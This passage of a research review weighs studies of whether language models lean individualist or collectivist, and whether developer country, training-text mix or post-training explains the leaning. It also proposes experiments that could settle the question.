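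The written answers are better evidence. In one question, a professor can give a bonus point to each student who submits a course evaluation, or to the whole class if enough students do. All four American models chose to reward individuals, and three of the four Chinese models chose to reward the whole class.

But the American models answered in English and the Chinese models in Chinese, so the prompt language could have produced some or all of the gap. The scoring could also have distorted it. Karinshak and colleagues combined the ratings of four judge models using weights fitted to 144 answers that people had rated, and the formula took 0.37 points off every answer in Chinese. That correction is larger than the gap in institutional collectivism (0.26 points), so if it is somewhat wrong for questions about collectivism, the true gap could be zero or twice as large. The in-group gap is larger,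 at 0.59 points, so an error in the correction is less likely to account for it.

Even the in-group gap between the models is the reverse of the gap between the two countries. In the survey figures that Karinshak and colleagues used, Americans scored higher on in-group collectivism than Chinese people did. The Chinese models' written answers matched the Chinese average almost exactly, while the American models' answers were well below the American average.

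A Japanese study, *Cultural Adaptability of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Gao, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), avoided the language problem by prompting every model in Japanese. It compared Japan's LLM-jp with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GLM-4. Its one prompt on individualism described Sato, an employee whose career goals may not fit the team's, and asked how Sato's colleagues would respond. Each model answered 50 times. GPT-4o and Llama gave strongly individualist answers, LLM-jp leaned individualist, and the two Chinese models, Qwen and GLM-4, gave mixed results.

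These results are hard to interpret because a program rated only the emotional tone of each answer, and Gao and colleagues counted a positive tone as individualist. A story in which coworkers warmly welcome Sato's decision to put the team first could therefore count as individualist. In the LLM-jp example they print, Sato reaffirms the team's objectives and raises its morale, so LLM-jp's score may only reflect a tendency to write happy endings.

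### Chinese models on the American side

In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave Hofstede's questionnaire to eight models in English, 50 times each, and told them to answer as "an average person". In a companion study, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), they gave it to six models 20 times each in English and again in Chinese. The two studies add different constants to the individualism index, so the table shows scores with those constants subtracted. Higher scores are more individualist.

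| Model | Developed in | *American Ghost*, English | *WEIRD Behavior*, English | *WEIRD Behavior*, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | 97 | 93 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 74 | 84 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | US | 71 | 74 | 70 |
| GPT-4.1 | US | 70 | 67 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | US | not tested | 49 | 82 |
| GPT-4 | US | 39 | 40 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 | US | 35 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4 | US | 19 | not tested | not tested |
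| Mistral Large | France | 0 | not tested | not tested |

In English, the two Chinese models were the most individualist in both studies. In Chinese, DeepSeek-V3 still had the highest score, but DeepSeek-V3.1's score dropped by 40 points. The American models in the first study scored between 19 and 71, so two models from the same country can differ by more than 50 points.

Some models hardly varied their answers, although Luther and Brown set the temperature to its maximum. Llama's score of 35 and Mistral's of 0 are what you would get from models that give the same answer every time, so a single changed answer could have given Llama the same score as GPT-4.1. Luther and Brown conclude that a model's alignment reflects its training data and not its country of origin. The scores are evidence against a simple effect of country, but Luther and Brown didn't examine any training data.

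*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison of ten Chinese and ten American models. It used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about what a person considers moral, and 19 World Values Survey items that ask whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. Haslett and colleagues then measured how closely each model's pattern of answers matched those of individual Chinese and American respondents, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

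On both surveys, the models' answers were more like Americans' than Chinese people's. On the World Values Survey items, the average gap in similarity was about 0.30, and only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese-built models than for the American ones. The country of origin made no detectable difference on the moral questionnaire. The researchers compared Chinese respondents with answers the models gave in Chinese, so English prompts can't explain why the models were closer to Americans. Five models refused to answer some of the World Values Survey items, so the main comparison on that survey covers only 15.

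However, neither survey directly tested individualism. The models resembled Americans on the World Values Survey items mainly because they were more accepting than Chinese respondents of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of corporal punishment and benefit fraud. On the moral questionnaire, the resemblance came from statements about caring for others and avoiding harm, which Americans and the models both rated very highly. Leaving out the statements about loyalty and authority, which are closer to collectivism, made the models look more American. Haslett and colleagues found tolerance in private life and something like Talhelm's "warm fuzzy" profile in Chinese models, but they didn't find that the models reject duties to a group.

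*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) concludes the opposite, that models reflect the values of the countries where they were built, but its figures for individualism give this little support. The researchers asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with statements from Kialo, a debate website. Agreeing that organ donation should be mandatory, for example, counted as strongly collectivist.

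The main comparison used only the statements on which the American and Chinese models had answered differently. If two groups agree on 95 statements out of 100, this method compares them on the other five, so it can make a small difference look large. When Negru and colleagues included all 116 statements relevant to individualism and prompted each model in its own country's main language, the scores on a scale from −2 to +2 were:

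- Llama 3: 0.35
- GPT-4.1: 0.15
- DeepSeek-R1: 0.13
- Qwen 2.5: 0.13

GPT-4.1 is almost level with the two Chinese models, and the remaining gap between the countries comes from Llama. Which answers count as individualist is also uncertain. The same four models that took the test labelled the statements. Four people checked a sample of the labels, and on individualism any two of them differed by 1.2 points on average, more than on any other dimension.

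### Instrument, language or generation?

The same model can look collectivist on one test and individualist on another. In Karinshak and colleagues' study, ERNIE 3.5's writing averaged 5.14 out of 7 for in-group collectivism, but the model had one of the highest individualism scores on the questionnaire that Tang and colleagues used. GPT-4 was strongly individualist in Fenech-Borg and colleagues' study but scored near the middle in Luther and Brown's. On *CDEval* (2023), an early benchmark built on Hofstede's dimensions, GPT-4's leaning depended on the topic. It favoured collectivism on questions about work and science, and individualism on questions about lifestyle and the arts.

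Prompt language probably explains part of the gap in *LLM-GLOBE*, since Lu and colleagues found that ERNIE gave more collectivist answers in Chinese. But it doesn't explain why the studies disagree. Even in Chinese, the two DeepSeek models averaged 72 on Luther and Brown's index and the four OpenAI models averaged 56. Negru and colleagues found no statistically detectable change in any of their four models' individualism scores when they switched language.

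The age of the models is another possible explanation. Most reports that Chinese models lean collectivist concern systems from 2023 and 2024. For example, according to Haslett and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found collectivist values in ChatGLM-2 and ERNIE and individualist values in GPT-3.5 and Gemini. Luther and Brown tested OpenAI's models in English and found that they became more individualist with each release, with scores rising from 40 for GPT-4 to 74 for GPT-5.

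But the trend did not appear in Chinese, and Claude Opus 4 scored only 19 although it came out in 2025. Haslett and colleagues' sample included older Chinese models such as Baichuan2, which also resembled Americans. The choice of test therefore explains more of the disagreement than the age of the models. To measure the effect of age properly, researchers would have to give successive models from several Chinese companies the same test in the same language. The newest models in these comparisons date from 2025, so any later change would not show up.

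### Politics is a separate question

There is better evidence that models from different regions describe politicians differently. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. In a new conversation, the same model rated how favourable its description was. The researchers labelled the figures with 61 tags, such as support for minority groups or for nationalisation, and averaged the ratings for each tag.

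Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with equality, human rights and minorities. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English. The people the American models described much more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models favoured were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

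These findings overlap with individualism as Akaliyski and colleagues use the term, which includes personal freedom and tolerance, but they provide little evidence about how models view duties within a family. A model could describe a dissident coldly and still advise a daughter to take a job abroad while her father needs help. The title of Buyl and colleagues' paper also overstates the evidence, because they didn't measure the opinions of the people who made the models. They found political differences among American models too, and between Chinese models aimed at domestic users and those aimed at international ones.

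### What a country of origin stands for

A model's country of origin can affect its answers only through other factors, such as the training text, the people hired to write and judge example answers, the company's policies, the law and any material taken from other developers' models. Two companies in the same country can differ in all of these except the law. Even for OpenAI's models alone, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* lists English prompts, skewed training text and the values of an American team as possible causes but can't separate them.

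Some models are hard to assign to one country. Buyl and colleagues count Vikhr Nemo as Russian and Silma as Saudi, but Vikhr Nemo is based on a model by the French company Mistral, and Silma is based on Google's Gemma.

Developers can also train a model on answers written by another company's model, a practice called distillation. Haslett and colleagues note that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this with GPT models, and that DeepSeek's model has reportedly identified itself as GPT-4. Distillation could carry an American leaning into a Chinese model. But it probably doesn't fully explain Luther and Brown's results, because in English both DeepSeek models scored far above GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and a plain copy should have scored about the same.

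The influences that come with a model's country of origin may also work against each other. If Chinese annotators made a model more collectivist and borrowed American answers made it more individualist, a researcher might find no difference between countries even though both had an effect.

The law is the one influence that all Chinese companies share. China's interim measures on generative AI, issued in 2023, require services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". Karinshak and colleagues suggest that regulation of this kind may help explain the differences they found. But the twelve official values include freedom and equality as well as patriotism and harmony, and none of them is caring for one's parents. A company could follow the rule closely without making its model more collectivist about family life.

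There is little sign so far that the rule has moved models' moral answers toward Chinese public opinion. The Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested resembled Americans nearly as much as the American models did, and rated homosexuality slightly more justifiable than the American models did. The rule may have more effect on models' political answers. Buyl and colleagues' results for activists and opposition politicians are consistent with this, but training text that already favoured the Chinese government could produce the same pattern. Neither study compared models from before and after the rule.

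Researchers may also be testing the wrong version of a model. A company can comply with the rule by filtering answers in its Chinese app, and the downloadable version doesn't include that filter. Asking both versions the same questions would show the effect of the filter and the app's hidden instructions, but not whether the company had already changed the model's training to comply.

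## Does the training text explain the leaning?

The training text probably explains part of the leaning, but nobody has measured how much. The usual account is that models learn mostly from English web pages, which come mostly from Western countries, and so pick up Western individualism. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, says that models absorb the assumptions and norms of English internet text. Fenech-Borg and colleagues call models "statistical mirrors of their cultural corpora", although their evidence is a comparison of two finished models.

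The training-text explanation depends on four claims: the training text over-represents some languages and places, that text is more individualist than other text, the model picks up this individualism in pretraining, and post-training does not remove it. There is good evidence for the over-representation but little evidence that the over-represented text is more individualist. Researchers have tested the other two claims mainly on things other than individualism.

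### Where the text comes from

English dominates the training text of several older models. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) puts its share at about 93 percent for GPT-3, 90 percent for Llama 2 and nearly 90 percent for Claude 2. English makes up only 50 to 60 percent of the web. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, and the shares for current models may be quite different.

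A language is also a poor guide to a place, since people write English in Lagos and Delhi as well as in Ohio. Nayeem and Rafiei tried to find out which English the models learn from. They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, covering both spelling and vocabulary, and counted how often each form appeared in six pretraining datasets. For each pair they calculated

American share = American count / (American count + British count)

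The average share of American forms ranged from 73 percent in Wikipedia to 87 percent in a collection of books for spelling, and from 61 to 75 percent for vocabulary. All 21 post-training datasets checked had the same tilt, and American forms accounted for 76 percent of their 28.9 million matches.

Whether American English is over-represented depends on the comparison. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so population alone would predict an even higher American share. But schools and newspapers in India, Nigeria and Australia also use British forms, and compared with all of those countries together, American English is clearly over-represented. Spelling can't separate British text from Nigerian text, which is the important difference for individualism. Britain is more individualist than the United States on Akaliyski and colleagues' index, so replacing American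 text with British text probably wouldn't make a model more collectivist.

Cohere Labs' *The Culture Funnel* (2026) used a language model to tag more than 5.6 million samples of training data for signs of culture, such as foods, holidays and social norms, and for the places involved. India appeared most often in the cultural material. In one large multilingual dataset, the 50 most frequent places included only one country each from Africa, South America and North America. Adding more languages brought in more places but soon stopped raising the share of text with cultural content.

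Tagging of this kind works best on culture that a writer makes explicit, so India's first place may not contradict the usual account, though it seems to. A page about Diwali is obviously about India, but an American advice column that assumes children move out at 18 may never mention the United States and could easily go untagged. Text about India may also come from people who have never lived there.

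Developers filter the text they collect for quality, and the filter may favour some writers over others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues applied a filter like the one used for GPT-3 to articles from American high school newspapers. It favoured articles from schools in wealthier, more educated areas. More educated people tend to be culturally closer to Western nations, so a filter like this could tilt the text further toward individualism. But all the newspapers were American, so the result doesn't show how the filter would treat text from Nigeria, and newer filters may behave differently.

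### Is the text individualist?

Researchers mostly assume that English web text is more individualist than other text. They usually cite surveys in which people in English-speaking countries give individualist answers, but what people publish can differ greatly from what they say in surveys.

A survey tries to reach a representative sample and asks everyone the same questions. On the web, a few people write a great deal, most write little, and they choose their own subjects. A woman who drives her father to every hospital appointment may never write about it, while someone who has stopped speaking to her father may ask thousands of strangers whether she was right. English text also includes scripture, obituaries and wedding speeches, where duty to family is a common theme, and a huge amount of material unrelated to either leaning, such as software manuals and hotel listings. Advice columns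 and self-help books probably lean individualist, but someone would have to measure the text as a whole to know whether it does too.

A text's leaning is difficult to measure. Earlier researchers counted words associated with individual choice or social obligation in digitised books, but a count of the word "duty" would include customs duty as well as duty to family. Mutaf, Ylandilolu and Atari (2026), in *Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers*, tried a method that takes account of whole passages, using 54,670 records from 21 Istanbul courts, dating from 1513 to 1911. They translated questionnaire items on individualism and collectivism into Ottoman Turkish, then used language models to turn the items and the records into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A record whose numbers were close to those of the individualism items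 got a high individualism score.

The team checked the methods against 440 records that three people trained in Ottoman history had labelled by hand. One measure was the chance that a method scores a record with the trait higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For individualism, the three models that the team had adapted to Ottoman legal language scored 0.42, 0.54 and 0.56, while an ordinary Turkish model without the adaptation scored 0.71.

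Mutaf and colleagues also asked chatbot-style models to label the records directly. Without examples, the models' accuracy on individualism was between 0.50 and 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5. With a few labelled examples in the prompt, the best model rose from 0.51 to 0.83, but its accuracy on collectivism fell from 0.74 to 0.63.

The human labels also had problems, and those for collectivism were too inconsistent to give a program a clear standard. The trained annotators agreed on individualism 88 percent of the time but on collectivism only 55 percent. One found collectivism in 205 of the 440 records, while the other two found it in 29 and 73.

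Ottoman legal prose is an unusually hard case, and modern web pages should be easier. But the study shows how strongly the type of document can affect the results. The annotators found individualism in 84 percent of the Istanbul records and collectivism in only 19 percent. This is probably because courts deal with named people who make claims, sign contracts and divide property, rather than because the city was strikingly individualist. The ten records that the team's main model scored highest for individualism each documented the freeing of an enslaved person. Mutaf and colleagues warn that the scores describe legal writing and shouldn't be read as the private beliefs of the population.

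A model trained on a country's court records, shopping sites and software forums may learn little about how families there treat their parents. The web text of two languages could therefore differ much less than their speakers do, or even differ in the opposite direction.

Researchers could compare the training text itself. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) set out to measure which way training documents lean politically. A similar study of individualism could collect advice columns, fiction and news in English, Chinese and Hindi, and have readers from several countries grade what each text says about family duty. It would need to report results for each type of text separately, since a dataset with more fiction might score differently from one with more news, even if both were in the same language.

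### From text to output

Models very likely absorb attitudes from their training text, since they get nearly everything else from it. Researchers have traced this process most closely for foods and clothes.

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used OLMo-7B, whose entire pretraining text is public and searchable. The researchers had the model complete sentences about what a neighbour of a given nationality probably likes to eat or is probably wearing. They collected 300 completions on each topic for each of 110 cultures, then searched the training text for the foods and clothing the model mentioned.

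For miso soup and Japan, say, they counted the documents that connect the two. A document qualified if it mentioned them close enough together and was mainly about Japan rather than other countries. They then calculated

contribution score = documents that connect the item to the culture / all documents that mention the item

The researchers concluded that the model had memorised the link between an item and a culture if that culture had a far higher score than the other cultures for which the model had produced the item. By this test, 46 percent of the foods and 26 percent of the clothes came from memorised links. Cultures that appear often in the training text had more memorised links, and some that appear rarely had none.

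Some of the remaining items, such as chicken, rice and T-shirts, came up for more than half of all the cultures, apparently because they are so common in the training text. The model also assigned items from one culture to another, such as kimonos to Koreans. Similarly, if "do what makes you happy" is common enough in the training text, a model might give everyone that advice. This is only an analogy, and the effect on advice would be harder to test, because you can search for "miso soup", but people express a duty to parents in many ways, often without using the word "duty".

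The method also can't show cause and effect. Li and colleagues found that the model's output matched patterns in the text, but they didn't change the text and retrain the model.

Work on Arabic shows that frequency isn't the only thing that matters. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, assembled 58,086 names of places, people, foods and other things from Arab and Western cultures, in both Arabic and English, and asked models to pick the name out of a passage. In Arabic passages, Llama 3.3 found Western place names 96 percent of the time and Arab ones 81 percent. In English translations of the same passages, it found nearly all of both.

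A shortage of text about Arab places doesn't fully explain the trouble. Naous and Xu estimated how often each name appears in Arabic web text and found that accuracy fell for names with more than a million appearances. Many of these names are also ordinary words. For example, the name of the dish makloube also means "flipped", so a model has to work out which meaning the writer intended. Models also did worse on names that resemble words in Persian, Urdu and other languages with the same script, and when the software that splits text into tokens treated a whole Arab name as one token. This happens more often when a model has a larger Arabic vocabulary.

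So a model can look Western in Arabic partly because it handles Arabic badly, and more Arabic text might not fix that. This could also make value tests less reliable, because a model that misreads the Arabic version of a question may give an answer it learned in English. But recognising makloube and advising a daughter about her father are very different tasks, and neither tracing study tested whether attitudes spread the same way names do.

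### Changing the text

The better way to test for a cause is to change the training text and see whether the answers change. AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) ran a partial version of this test in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, comparing four existing models trained on different mixes of languages. They told each model to answer 30 World Values Survey questions as one of 303 people from Egypt or 303 from the United States, matched for age, sex, class, education and marital status. They compared the model's answers with the real person's, leaving out cases in which the matched Egyptian and American had answered alike.

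In the table, 100 would be a perfect match, and near misses get partial credit. Each figure is an average across English and Arabic prompts.

| Model | Training text | Match with Egyptians | Match with Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mostly English | 48.6 | 64.9 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | Mostly English | 46.3 | 63.1 |
| AceGPT-Chat | LLaMA-2-Chat, trained further on Arabic and English | 47.8 | 52.8 |
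| mT0-XXL | More balanced mix of languages | 45.9 | 55.5 |

All four models matched Americans better than Egyptians. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that a suitable mix of languages in pretraining improves a model's match with a culture, but on these figures the extra Arabic mostly reduced the match with Americans. AceGPT's match with Americans was ten points lower than LLaMA-2's, and its match with Egyptians was less than two points higher.

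A model that had become worse at playing a role, or that answered more randomly, could produce much the same pattern. The Arabic training looks better under a stricter measure that counts only exact matches. On that measure, AceGPT's score rose five points for Egyptians and fell nine for Americans, and the model ended up slightly closer to the Egyptians.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. AceGPT's developers started from a finished chatbot and trained it further, and mT0 differs from the others in many ways besides its languages. The models were also told to answer as particular people, so the results are weak evidence of their default leaning. Models trained on a lot of Chinese text still give Western answers on many surveys, as the map positions above and Haslett and colleagues' comparison showed.

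In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) controlled the training much more tightly, using the same design and training recipe for 40 small models. Some learned only English, and others learned English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and Indonesian. They then examined how each model represented 1,000 English concepts internally.

They placed every concept along 50 scales, such as white to red or individualism to collectivism. A wedding dress might be nearer to red in a model that had also learned Chinese, for example. Two models trained on the same language will also differ a little by chance, because each starts from different random numbers. So for each second language they calculated

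language effect = (difference between the bilingual and English-only models) − (average difference between two English-only models)

The result was above zero in all 32 comparisons, although the uncertainty was large for some languages. It stayed above zero when both models had seen equal amounts of English, when both had trained for equally long, and when they shared no English documents. The second language therefore changes how a model represents English concepts, and different second languages can push the same concept in opposite directions.

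This seems to be the closest anyone has come to the right experiment, and individualism is one of the 50 scales. But the main results combine all the scales, and the researchers measured only internal representations. They didn't ask the models about values or give them any post-training. They also trained only one model for each combination of language and training condition, so part of the apparent effect of Persian may be due to chance.

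Learning any second language may also rearrange a model's concepts, because the model has to fit more words into the same space. A model trained on English pages and their Chinese translations might also differ from an English-only model, even without any text from China. The experiment can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of what its speakers write.

### Does post-training leave it in place?

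Even a leaning that a model picks up in pretraining might not reach users, because developers change the model's behaviour in post-training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, separated the effects of the two stages by giving models different pretraining and then identical post-training. They aimed to make models safer and didn't test individualism.

They wrote a list of principles and had a language model add short first-person comments to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Each comment reflected on the document in light of the principles, and a special marker identified it as the assistant's. The comments made up about half a percent of the training text. One model was trained on them throughout pretraining, another was trained on the same comments only near the end, and others were not trained on them at all.

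After the same post-training, the models had different priorities. In dilemmas that set one value against another, the model trained on the comments from the start prioritized truthfulness and justice, while the model trained on them late and the models never trained on them prioritized learning and creativity. The early model also chose a risky or dishonest option about 19 percentage points less often than the late one. Varying the share of safety examples in post-training between 0 and 60 percent had little effect on these results.

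Values from pretraining can survive post-training, and about half a percent of the text can be enough to change them. This is a problem for any explanation based on English making up 90 percent of the text. The share of English may matter less than which of the many voices in the text the model adopts when it answers as an assistant. The comments had a great advantage because the marker tied them to the assistant from the start. Ordinary advice columns and sermons have no such marker, so their influence is probably weaker.

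The better choices in the dilemmas also depended on the kind of post-training. They appeared when the example answers were in the same reflective voice as the comments, and largely disappeared when the example answers to the same prompts were ordinary ones. Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training selects a character the model has already learned but can't add values that were missing from pretraining. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, since they used only supervised fine-tuning on models far smaller than commercial ones.

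Evidence from existing models is mixed. *DailyDilemmas* (2024), a test built from everyday moral choices, compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3-70B. The base model preferred traditional values by 3.64 percent and the post-trained model by 0.08 percent, and the two hardly differed on the other dimensions taken from the World Values Survey. The researchers suggest that both training stages may have used mostly Western text. If so, the comparison can't show which stage produced the leaning, because either could have done it alone.

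*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that pretraining can also influence post-training. Developers build reward models, which score an assistant's answers in RLHF, from existing language models. Of the ten reward models compared, those built from Meta's Llama scored words about agency (personal competence and achievement) higher, while those built from Google's Gemma scored words about communion (warmth and connection to others) higher. Two developers could therefore collect the same human preferences and still push their assistants toward different values. Llama and Gemma both come from American companies, so a simple contrast between Western and non-Western text doesn't explain this difference. Communion is also closer to general warmth than to binding duty, so the Gemma-based models aren't necessarily collectivist in Talhelm's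 sense.

A study of international politics, however, suggests that leanings come mainly from post-training rather than the training text. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports that six of seven base models were close to neutral and took sides only after post-training. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen, which had learned mainly from Chinese text, scored −0.15 on a scale where positive numbers favour China, not detectably different from zero. After post-training it scored 2.91. The exception was the base version of GLM 4, another Chinese model, which had clear leanings that post-training reduced.

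The average answer of Qwen's base model was near zero, although it should already have favoured China if models simply reproduced the leaning of their training text. The model may have learned to imitate both writers friendly to China and writers hostile to it, whose answers cancel out, and post-training may have selected one of the two. This would fit Minder and colleagues' idea of selection. It would also mean that a base model's average answer is a poor guide to what it learned.

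### The experiment that would decide it

To settle the question, researchers would have to pretrain otherwise identical models on different mixes of text and give them the same value tests before and after the same post-training. No published study appears to have done this. Mukherjee and colleagues varied the languages but did no post-training and didn't test values. Minder and colleagues tested values after identical post-training, without varying the languages.

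The design would need to separate language from content. With English and Chinese, for example, it could use four kinds of text:

- English pages by American writers
- the same American pages in Chinese translation
- Chinese pages by writers in China
- the same Chinese pages in English translation

If the models trained on text by Chinese writers were more collectivist in both languages, the cause would be what people write. If the models trained on Chinese-language text were more collectivist regardless of who wrote it, the cause would be something about the language or the translation. If the four models differed before post-training but not after it, the training text would have an effect that users never see.

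The tests should include direct questions about duty to parents as well as the usual survey items. For the base models, researchers could compare the probabilities the models assign to each answer option, as Dang and colleagues did with their dilemmas. They should also record how much the answers vary with the surrounding text, in case an average near the middle hides strong leanings in both directions.

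Researchers need to choose the post-training examples carefully, because using the same ones for every model doesn't make them neutral. If the examples sound like American chatbot answers, they may fit one model's pretraining better than another's, and so bring out that model's values more strongly. Repeating the experiment with a second set of examples by writers in China would be safer. Researchers should also use more than one model design. *Beyond Training for Cultural Awareness* fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models and found that the link between a dataset's features and scores on cultural tests depended strongly on the model.

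Size is the main obstacle. Minder and colleagues' early comments changed the priorities of their larger model, but not those of a model about half the size trained on a fifth as much text. A small experiment that found no effect would therefore prove little. *Train Once, Answer All* describes running ten pretraining experiments in a single training run to save money. That works when each experiment adds its own small piece of text and measures its own result. It wouldn't work for a change to the whole language mix, which needs several separately trained models for each version to rule out chance.

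## What does post-training do to the leaning?

Post-training makes a model's answers more alike, but there is no good evidence that it generally makes them more individualist. In the few comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions, some models moved toward personal choice and others toward the local norm. Much of the change seems to come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

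A model can lose variety without acquiring a new leaning. Suppose a base model answers the question about the daughter and her father ten times, and graders score each answer from 1 (put the family first) to 5 (put your own plans first). Two answers get each score, so the average is 3. If all ten answers score 3 after post-training, the average is unchanged, but no answer makes a firm case for staying or for going. If all ten score 4, the model has lost variety and also moved toward individualism.

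Comparing a model before and after post-training is difficult because the base model may continue a question instead of answering it. To prompt an answer, researchers add a word such as "Response:", turn the question into an unfinished sentence, or show the model a few answered examples first. Some of the measured change may therefore come from the different prompt, or from the base model answering partly at random.

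### The example answers set the stance

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed models through post-training and tested them along the way. They started with four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3, none with more than 8 billion parameters (adjustable values). At regular intervals they put 550 questions to each model, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and climate action. The questions came from PRISM, a collection of prompts that people from 75 countries wrote for chatbots. The model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. For each stance, the researchers calculated

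drift = average probability at the end of a training stage − average probability at the start

If the average probability of a neutral answer rises from 0.2 to 0.5, for example, the drift is 0.3.

Two popular sets of example answers for supervised fine-tuning had different effects on the smaller Llama model's answers about immigration. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. Alpaca consists of instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote, starting from 175 examples by people. Training on WildChat made the model much more neutral, with a drift of 0.38. Training on Alpaca hardly changed its neutral answers (0.01) but increased its supportive answers by 0.15.

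The models were copying the stances in the examples. On the 11 topics, 72.3 percent of WildChat's samples were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive. The datasets' designers wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold a view on immigration, but the models also learned the stance in the example answers.

The change was also fast. The Llama model reached peak neutrality on immigration within the first 9 percent of its training on WildChat. The researchers saved a copy of the model only every 500 steps, about 8 percent of that run, so the change may have been even faster.

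Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimisation, using two standard datasets of paired answers and three methods: DPO, PPO (the method most associated with RLHF) and SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO. They conclude that this stage causes little or no change in values. This fits their results for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13, but it fits climate action less well, because SimPO raised supportive answers by 0.27, well above the 0.15 that they count as a real effect of Alpaca. Neutral answers fell by between 0.05 and 0.24 on all three topics in their table under all three methods.

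They attribute the small changes to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, they had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They then trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones.

With this clearer contrast, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 when the preferred answers were supportive. When the preferred answers were opposed, it moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. SimPO had a smaller effect (0.15 with supportive preferred answers), and PPO had almost no effect, probably because it penalises the model for departing from what it learned in supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation can change values, but how much depends on the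 method and on whether the paired answers express different values.

The same could easily happen with family duty. Suppose both answers in a pair advise the daughter to take the job, but one is warmer. A rater in Lagos who thinks the daughter should stay can only pick the warmer answer, so the model isn't trained on the rater's view of what daughters owe their fathers.

The study doesn't show whether post-training makes models more or less individualist, because its topics are mostly political. The closest topic is "family and relationship values", where support means accepting non-traditional relationships and opposition means defending traditional family structures. This topic resembles the tolerance in Akaliyski and colleagues' index and has little to do with caring for a parent. Models probably pick up stances on duty from examples in the same way, but someone would have to measure the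 direction.

### Personal preference or local custom?

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, using scenarios in which a local custom conflicts with what somebody wants. At a meal in India, for instance, a guest can wait for the host to begin or start while the food is hot. The model must choose between following the custom and allowing the preference. The researchers took the customs from two existing collections, which cover 75 and 149 countries, and had GPT-4o write the conflicting preferences.

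Post-training moved the models in different directions. Llama shifted furthest toward allowing personal preferences, and Qwen shifted slightly the same way. Mistral shifted furthest toward following customs, and DeepSeek also moved in that direction. Four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, can't represent the whole industry, but they cast doubt on the idea that post-training always pushes a model toward individualism. *DailyDilemmas* found a small move away from traditional values in a larger Llama model, which fits the result for Llama here but not the results for Mistral and DeepSeek.

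Following a custom isn't the same as being collectivist, however. The customs in the scenarios include tipping 15 to 20 percent in an American restaurant and entering a Finnish sauna without a swimsuit. The person with the preference is often a visitor, and even a committed individualist might well wait for an Indian host to start eating. After post-training, Mistral stuck to the custom even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it. That looks more like a habit of choosing the respectful-sounding option than concern for the group.

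Borah and colleagues suggest that training for politeness leads models to favour customs, while training for helpfulness leads them to favour the user's wishes. This is plausible, but they didn't examine the companies' training data. Researchers could test it by fine-tuning one copy of a base model on polite examples and another on accommodating ones, then giving both the same scenarios.

People in five countries also judged the scenarios, and they agreed with one another least when the scenario was set in their own country. The models could often match the majority's choice but were poor at reproducing how divided people were, with a correlation of at most 0.24.

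### The loss of spread

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, directly measured how much of people's disagreement remains in a model's answers after post-training. Each prompt described a real World Values Survey participant in about 60 words, including age, sex, country, religion and how traditional and trusting the person was. The model answered a survey question as that person, and Ziaei compared its answer with the person's real one. The test covered participants from 12 countries and six questions, with 10,000 pairs of a person and a question.

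For each country and question, Ziaei calculated

dispersion retention = standard deviation of the model's answers / standard deviation of people's answers

Dispersion retention is 1 when the simulated people differ from one another as much as the real ones do. If the standard deviation is 3 points for real Kenyans' answers and 1.5 points for simulated Kenyans' answers, dispersion retention is 0.5.

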